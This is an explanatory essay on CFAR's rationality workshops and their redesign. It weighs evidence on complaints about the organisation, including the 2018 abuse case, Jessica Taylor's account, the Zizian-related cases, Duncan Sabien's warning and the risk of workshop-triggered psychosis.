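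One alumnus now thinks the training led them to do something harmful. A workshop about ten years earlier had finally got them to act, and they had begun studying how to make AI more capable. The training had made them better at pursuing a goal without improving the goal, and they saw no clear way to prevent this, since CFAR was already trying to get people to think about consequences.

### The case for emotional work

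Richard, who attended a joint MIRI and CFAR workshop in 2018, has since come to believe that emotional blocks are the main reason people make bad decisions. In the discussion of Salamon's fundraiser, Richard pointed to a range of retreats that try to remove these blocks, including the Landmark Forum, the successor to the Forum seminar. On this view, murphyjitsu is useful mainly because it lets people get round the pain of imagining failure, and someone who dealt with that pain would hardly need the technique. Richard also thought most classes in CFAR's handbook would get in the way of a person who needed to learn to cry, because they ask people to analyse.

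Salamon wants people to work as a scientist can, noticing that an explanation feels slightly off, staying with that feeling until it becomes clearer, and then checking it against the evidence. She thinks the emotional retreats do some of the work with feelings well but are much worse than CFAR at checking against evidence. She also dislikes the aim of "solving psychology", because it divides a person into a psychologist and a patient.

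Richard's theory has the same weakness as the old CFAR's, because people who have just had an intense emotional experience are poor judges of whether it will improve their decisions. Fisher and colleagues found no lasting benefits from the original Forum. Another commenter had taken a course from the Art of Accomplishment, one of the programmes Richard recommended, which required participants to say something upsetting to their partners. The commenter's partner cried, and the commenter saw no benefit. Emotional work may still help people whom reasoning techniques don't help, but Richard offered no evidence that it leads to better decisions in general.

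### How the redesign answers the diagnosis

Salamon thinks part-time teaching is healthier for the instructors, many of whom had a hard time during the years of full-time work and constant travel. They also bring back ideas from the rest of their lives, and they can discuss closing CFAR more calmly when it isn't their only source of income or meaning. She credits Yudkowsky with saying that this work should be mixed with something else, and admits she hadn't believed him. But a second job helps test the techniques only if the instructors use them there and notice when they don't work.

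Guests are now supposed to judge for themselves. Instructors may say that they have spent a long time refining a class, but they try not to imply that this is a reason to believe them. Salamon wants guests to run many small experiments and keep what visibly helps. A reader who had never attended argued that if CFAR has particular techniques to teach, it is bound to direct people to some extent, which guests may find disorienting in a format presented as an open exchange. The reader suggested telling guests which parts are fixed, which would be sensible because many of the classic classes have set steps.

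The readiness to close is also meant to make CFAR more honest. Between 2014 and 2020, Salamon panicked whenever people seriously criticised CFAR in public, because she expected many of her staff to lose heart. She felt she had to change course, refute the critic, or keep such critics from speaking up next time, for example by withholding information. In 2025 she told potential donors that some former colleagues opposed the restart, including Duncan Sabien, who had publicly warned people not to attend.

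Salamon is considering a new alumni community in which membership lapses after a year or two unless members volunteer, donate or make something for the others. Earlier alumni would have to ask to join. This might bring back some of the early years' energy, but it could also narrow the group again, since the people who contribute will tend to be those who already feel at home.

### Early signs from the new workshops

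Salamon marked the problem of power over guests as apparently solved after the November 2025 workshop. She had felt relaxed around the participants, and the instructors enjoyed reading the exit surveys, which used to unsettle them. Jack Carroll, another instructor, reported liking the participants for the first time instead of feeling "at war" with them. Carroll later called this an exaggeration, explaining that they had always liked people but had felt like CFAR's representative at the old workshops, with cool skills to display, and had hidden as much as possible when not in class. Carroll attributed the change partly to CFAR and partly to being less socially anxious.

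These impressions are good evidence that the staff felt better, which was one of the aims. They are weaker evidence about the guests, because the people now reporting that the old problems have gone failed to notice them at the time. Favourable exit surveys don't distinguish the new workshops from the old ones, because guests were delighted with both. The harm that worries Salamon most, a gradual loss of independent judgement, would take years to appear.

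The Australian guest, who was not on the staff, posted *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* about three weeks after the January 2026 workshop. The guest does not mention any pressure to work on AI and describes an environment where it was comfortable to ask questions. That fits Salamon's hopes, though a short post could easily leave out such pressure.

The guest gained most from Questing, where talking through their current research problems with instructors saved them at least 20 hours of work. Salamon had found this kind of help with outside problems missing in 2022. But the guest described it as closer to professional advice, which they could probably have got elsewhere, though they doubted they would have raised the problems in a less open setting. They thought much of a workshop's value came from the instructors and experienced participants, and guessed that a local group using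 the same materials would get about 20% of the value.

At least one guest still went for the rather traditional reason of learning from authorities, having understood CFAR's offer as experienced rationalists teaching what had helped them most. An instructor told the guest, roughly, that CFAR had little hope of teaching someone all 19 skills from scratch, but could help someone who had 17 find the last two. The guest felt they had gained about two, which is modest and believable, but means that the workshops may do little for beginners. After counting a day of flights from Australia, the guest wasn't sure the trip had been worth it overall. Salamon has asked guests to make this sort of judgement.

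The redesign has done least to address the lack of an outside test. In her 2025 announcement, Salamon listed this among her unsolved puzzles and compared CFAR with Burning Man, the festival in the Nevada desert. People there experiment with their identities, but many also have to repair complicated electronic sculptures without spare parts, and they can tell whether a repair worked by whether the sculpture lights up. One reader offered to run data-analysis puzzles with known answers during the workshops. Salamon liked the idea but feared that online activities would distract people from one another. She said she would set a timer for five minutes and look for a way to do it before declaring it impossible.

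## Complaints about conduct and duty of care

CFAR has largely accepted the best-documented complaint about its conduct. In September 2018, three posts on the website Medium described abuse by a man in the Berkeley rationality community. CFAR had let him attend and help at its events since 2015. Five months before the posts appeared, a panel CFAR had set up for such matters looked into a complaint about him and advised against a ban.

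### The disputes council and the 2018 case

CFAR appointed the panel, the Alumni Community Disputes Council, in 2017. It had three unpaid members, one of whom was on CFAR's staff. In January 2018 a former partner of the man brought the council allegations of abuse. The council left these out of its report for privacy reasons, so Salamon and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, who led CFAR at the time, followed its advice without knowing what the accuser had said. They later decided that they should have been suspicious anyway. In a March 2019 review of the case, CFAR wrote that the council's report repeated the man's stories about himself almost word for word and read largely like a press release on his behalf.

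When the Medium posts came out, the council emailed a number of people about its investigation. The email named the accuser, who had trusted the council to be discreet, and wrongly claimed that the posts contained nothing new. On 21 September CFAR disbanded the council, provisionally banned the man and apologised. It made the ban permanent in November. By the time of the review, CFAR believed that he had physically, sexually and emotionally abused at least two partners, though this is not a court finding. A blogger who posts as defenderofthebasic and works with the man says that he did nothing wrong, basing this mainly on knowing him in person.

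Unlike the two earlier statements, the review also disclosed how much access the man had been given. He had attended two workshops and had been a volunteer or contractor at three other programmes. He told several staff members that he wanted to take "control of CFAR", which most of them understood as an offer of help they didn't need. Many of them found him manipulative and kept him away from some events, but they had no consistent policy.

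The programmes he helped at included the 2017 European summer camp for high-school students, where he invited a student under 18 to leave early and join him at Burning Man. He had first persuaded a CFAR staff member to ask the camp's director for permission. Other staff stepped in to stop it, but the student had already decided not to go. The student doesn't feel harmed. CFAR said it knew of no serious harm from his involvement in its events but wouldn't be surprised to learn of some, because many people had met him there or trusted him more for having seen him there.

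CFAR blamed itself for spending a lot of time on its classes and little on vetting guests and volunteers, and for relying on its staff's judgement of people when the man was apparently working hard to influence that judgement. It had the impression that he had sometimes got staff to ignore their gut reactions to him, although CFAR teaches people to consult such reactions. It introduced stronger reference checks and restrictions on who could attend, and made it easier for staff to veto an invitation.

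The critical essay *CFAR, responsibility and bureaucracy* objects that any organisation might have come up with these measures, and that CFAR should have investigated the reasoning that led to the mistake. That investigation would have been worthwhile, but ordinary procedures suit this problem well. A reference check can work even if the applicant has charmed all the staff. In this case, a search of the man's old writings might have shown that several other communities had already thrown him out.

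The staff member who had asked for permission left CFAR in November 2018. According to the review, which didn't name this person, they would have no future staff or volunteer role but would remain welcome among the alumni. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon identified them as Michael "Valentine" Smith, one of the four founders, and wrote that she was considering bringing him back to teach. She had worked with him for two years at a CFAR spin-off and found it comfortable. Her main reservation was that his natural style was more charismatic than she now wanted from instructors.

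Salamon put this in a fundraising post so that anyone who objected could refuse to donate or urge others to refuse. That is much more open than CFAR was in 2018. But she linked to the old review without retelling the incident, and one reader couldn't find Smith in it. She also didn't say how Smith now sees his part in what happened, which a parent or donor would probably want to know.

### Jessica Taylor's account

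Jessica Taylor, whom CFAR featured in its 2017 case studies, was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) describes her psychotic break in October 2017. She had taken psychedelic drugs to try to fix several mental problems at once. She spent one or two weeks in a psychiatric hospital, believing for a time that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world. By her count, at least three other people in the immediate circle around MIRI and CFAR went into psychiatric institutions.

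Much of her account concerns MIRI as an employer. Around 2017 its leaders came to expect human-level AI within about twenty years, and the organisation became secretive. Managers told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. People discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when such AI would arrive, saying that discussing it might bring the danger closer. She finds it unsurprising that, after hearing for over a year that a blog post might help destroy the world, she came to believe her thoughts could too.

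Taylor's main complaint about CFAR is about "debugging", in which one person helps another with a personal problem. At workshops, guests do this in pairs as equals. Among the staff and their friends, Taylor writes, people with more standing debugged those with less, and Salamon did much of it. Taylor had also heard that CFAR mixed debugging with discussions of internal conflicts, which could end with someone leaving. An employee being debugged during such a conflict would find it hard to tell whether a colleague wanted to help them or to win an argument.

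Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood some conversations. For instance, she wrote that he had often talked about the need for a plan to save the world, in which a small group might use advanced AI to take control. Soares said he had offered this as his best concrete idea, without much confidence in it, and that when he said "we" he meant humanity, not MIRI. Taylor added a link to his correction.

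The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander disputed the cause of the illnesses. He wrote that most, and perhaps all, of the people in Taylor's cluster had been involved with a former head of MIRI or with another breakaway group. He said the former head encouraged people to see ordinary society as corrupt and sometimes to take psychedelics, which made some of them paranoid about MIRI and CFAR. Alexander admitted he had no hard evidence for all of this. After talking to the former head, who denied it, Alexander added that they agreed there had been a cluster of related cases around 2017, but that the man might not have been central to it.

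Taylor (2021) answered two months later in *Occupational Infohazards*. She says that she had taken psychedelics before she knew the former head well, and already thought that people around her were behaving harmfully. At least two other former MIRI employees had become psychotic without much contact with either group. She put more weight on her work, which included thinking about whether a future AI might torture enormous numbers of people. During her illness she imagined that she had created hell.

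Nobody can settle this from a handful of cases, because the people concerned shared friends, ideas, fears about AI and in some cases drugs, any of which could have been a cause. *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*, a forum post that reproduces part of a Bloomberg article, mentions AI researchers who thought stress about the apocalypse was contributing to psychotic breaks. But the article's example is Taylor, so it adds little to her own account.

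The complaint about debugging has better support, because Salamon has since said something similar. She wrote in 2025 that CFAR had a set of potentially invasive techniques, which are "iffy at best" when someone who cares about a project uses them to push a colleague to work harder on it. In the discussion of *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, she said that she had harmed people by trying to talk to parts of their minds that weren't ready for outside pressure. These were often people who felt that their lives wouldn't matter unless they kept a job at CFAR or MIRI, and most weren't guests at mainline workshops. Taylor doesn't regret choosing MIRI over Google or a university, where she thinks she might have fared no better.

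### The 2019 protest and the criminal cases

On 15 November 2019, four people in Guy Fawkes masks arrived at a camp in northern California where CFAR was about to hold an alumni reunion. According to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, children nearby became scared, and police called in SWAT teams, closed miles of highway and arrested all four. The reunion resumed the next day. Taylor says the protesters were handing out pamphlets against MIRI and CFAR. She had first heard that someone close to CFAR told the police the protesters had a gun, which they didn't. She later corrected this, writing that the camp's administrators had made the call, although a CFAR executive had contacted the police about the group earlier.

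One of the four was Ziz LaSota, a blogger. According to Taylor, LaSota's followers had split off from the community around CFAR because they thought it was corrupt. They had been making accusations against CFAR's leaders for months. In December 2019 Pete Michaud, by then a former executive director, publicly defended Salamon against what he called "untrue and ungrounded accusations".

Reporters now call LaSota's circle the Zizians. Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution*, describes them as a cultlike group linked to six deaths. As of 12 November 2026, the prosecution he reports on is for gun offences. LaSota also appeared in a Maryland court in January for a hearing on trespassing, gun and drug charges.

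A separate federal case in Vermont concerns the fatal shooting of a US Border Patrol agent in January 2025. The defendant, Teresa Youngblut, could face the death penalty if a jury convicts her. *'If you can't do it, I'll do it'* (Keays, 2026) covers a hearing on 28 September 2026, the first in more than a year. *'Substantial concerns'* (Keays, 2026) reports that in July Youngblut's lawyers questioned the accuracy of law enforcement officers' accounts of the shooting. According to *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026), the lawyers had spent 18 months waiting for prosecutors to share the evidence and feared that officers might delete material from their personal phones.

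The known connection between these cases and CFAR is social. LaSota's group formed among people who knew the Berkeley rationality community, and LaSota had talked with some of its leading figures before turning against them. None of these reports traces the violence to anything that CFAR taught. Youngblut was 22 in July 2026, so she was about 15 or 16 at the time of the protest and is very unlikely to have attended a mainline workshop before the 2020 pause.

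The group also had practices of its own. LaSota told Taylor that she and her friends believed each half of the brain was a separate person, and that they tried to put one half to sleep at a time. Nothing like this appears among CFAR's classes. The group shared CFAR's broader belief that people can and should rework their own minds, but many meditators and therapy patients also hold it.

Salamon does see a possible indirect connection between workshops and cults in general. She fears that obedient guests will be easier for a cult leader to exploit, and writes of this fear, "I speak from experience." She doesn't say which experience she means.

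### Duncan Sabien's warning

When Salamon announced the new workshops in 2025, Duncan Sabien replied that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going. Sabien had been CFAR's curriculum director and the main writer of its handbook, but he had had no dealings with CFAR since 2019. He said he had "directly observed" that some staff didn't reliably put guests' interests first. According to Sabien, they had their own agendas, often unstated, which could reduce a guest's interests to second or third priority or lower, and AI safety was only one of these agendas. He said that several of these staff were still on the team, and that in June 2022 he had warned at least one of them not to take part in anything like a restart.

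Sabien also said that more than 95% of participants seemed unaffected by these problems. He was worried about the rest, whom he thought some staff would try to manoeuvre if they saw a use for them. He believed workshops make people vulnerable because they spend days away from home, questioning their goals and habits among higher-status instructors.

If 5% of CFAR's roughly 1,800 attendees had been affected, that would be 90 people, and CFAR's surveys could easily have missed them. For example, there would have been about a 40% chance that none of the 18 alumni who gave such high ratings in the early survey was affected. Sabien made a similar point about the votes on his comment, which stood at −2 after 18 people had voted. He took this to mean that nearly half agreed with him, and argued that this was exactly what one would expect if some guests were harmed and most weren't, since the majority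 would sincerely report that the staff had looked after them well. This is true, but the votes would look much the same if he were mistaken and some readers simply trusted him.

Sabien's warning described no specific incidents. One reader objected that this created an "unanswerable miasma", because people could repeat for years that a former insider had disowned CFAR while CFAR had no particular charge to answer. Details would also let readers decide whether the behaviour was serious. Sabien replied that he was being as specific as he could within constraints he wished he didn't have. The objection is a good one, although people who know of misconduct often have to protect someone's privacy. Without details, readers can judge only how credible Sabien is. He had three years' experience at CFAR, but another commenter wrote that he had been very unhappy there, especially in his dealings with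 Salamon. CFAR's leaders have said that his departure was unrelated to the 2018 case.

Salamon denied the central charge. She said she had always felt a duty of care and had generally told guests when she hoped to recruit them for AI safety. The mistakes she had been describing since 2020 concerned how people think in groups, not failures of honesty, kindness or confidentiality towards individuals. Another reader remarked that people who disclose a conflict of interest usually remain just as biased, and Salamon accepted that this might be true.

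A colleague who had worked with her on the workshops for computer scientists largely supported her. Those events were openly part of MIRI's hiring, and most or all guests had probably had a technical interview beforehand. But about a quarter of the programme was Circling, in which people sit together and talk about what they are feeling at that moment. The colleague wrote that it could feel callous to spend days in personal conversation with someone and then quickly decide in a staff meeting to reject them. The colleague knew of no guest whom the staff had exploited or treated badly, and said that unhappy guests mostly felt they had wasted their time.

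These accounts support part of what Sabien said. Some staff plainly had aims besides the guest's welfare, as Salamon's own story of ranking guests by their usefulness to AI safety also shows. The accounts conflict over whether staff hid those aims and whether they ever acted on them at a guest's expense. Sabien says he saw this happen, and nobody has published evidence that would settle it.

Salamon now accepts that a workshop is "a somewhat risky activity" compared with a weekend of tennis. She suspects that some past guests suffered subtle damage to their skills, outlook or taste, which neither they nor the staff could easily notice, and she expects some of this to continue. She still thinks the old workshops were good for people on the whole. In her fundraising post that December, she acknowledged Sabien's opposition and quieter doubts from old friends and colleagues, but said that most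 people she had heard from were pleased. Two former instructors, Lauren Lee and Adam Scholl, had publicly welcomed the restart.

### The risk of mania and psychosis

CFAR now tells applicants that workshops may trigger mania or psychosis in people prone to them. Salamon gave the figures behind this warning in 2025. Of the roughly 1,800 people who had attended events of four and a half days or more, she knew of two who had a full manic or psychotic episode during the event or shortly afterwards. The first was an early participant who had had a milder episode a couple of years before, after reading the Sequences. During the class on comfort zone exploration, around 2018, the second took cannabis that another guest had supplied without the staff's knowledge. This person may also have had a milder episode before.

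Two cases in 1,800 is about one in 900. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 7,000 to one in 250, and Salamon may not have heard of every episode. For comparison, she also looked at people who had committed to a workshop but not yet attended, and knew of one who had become manic or psychotic. The difference between one case and two could easily be chance. But people usually wait weeks or months for a workshop, and the two episodes occurred within a much shorter period, so the comparison does not rule out a real effect.

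Research on similar events is consistent with a low rate but can't establish what it is. The 1987 study of large group seminars found no psychiatric casualties among more than 300 participants. If CFAR's rate of one in 900 applied there, the chance of seeing no cases in a group of 300 would be about 70%. People who run meditation retreats and self-help courses have also told Salamon that they occasionally see such episodes, but they gave her no figures.

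Her count covers only episodes that closely followed an event, so it leaves out people like Taylor, whose illness developed over months of working and living in the community. One reader thought psychosis was far more common among rationalists than in the Mormon congregation of their childhood, where they knew of a single case. Salamon guessed that the rationality community is unusually prone to it and that Mormons are unusually good at avoiding it. The reader also thought CFAR should be more alarmed, since psychosis is a failure to tell what is real and rationality training ought to make that less likely. Someone else compared the techniques to Linux, an operating system that lets experts do more but lets beginners break things that used to work.

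Salamon says she has spent about 200 hours over fifteen years trying to understand the problem. She suspects that such episodes often happen when a mind is trying to reorganise itself, which is also what many guests come to a workshop to do. If so, CFAR can't eliminate the risk without giving up part of what it offers.

CFAR's main safeguard is its advice that people with a history of mania or psychosis stay away or ask a psychiatrist first. It also asks everyone to leave cannabis and other recreational drugs at home. By one customer's account, the meditation company Jhourney goes further and refuses people who have ever had a psychotic episode and people on most kinds of psychiatric medication. CFAR's advice is easier to ignore, particularly for a keen applicant whose only episode was mild. Both people in Salamon's count seem to have roughly fit that description.

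The staff also try to recognise warning signs, which they began to study after the first case. For someone with mild symptoms, Salamon suggests sleep, ordinary tasks such as gardening or washing up, and no alcohol, coffee or drugs. She also suggests putting off philosophy and major decisions, not driving, and perhaps seeing a psychiatrist.

Guests have less protection against other guests. In 2019 CFAR promised to err on the side of caution when inviting people. Salamon now says that full protection is not among CFAR's highest priorities, and that she will accept some risk of admitting the wrong person to avoid turning away too many others. She warns guests not to assume that she or her colleagues are good judges of character. The 2019 review named someone at the Centre for Effective Altruism who would take complaints from people who preferred not to approach CFAR, but it didn't propose a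 new disputes council.

A simple follow-up would provide more information about the risk than Salamon's memory. Guests already get four coaching calls after a workshop. CFAR could also have an outsider ask each guest, a month and a year after the workshop, whether they had been ill or felt that anyone had pressured them.
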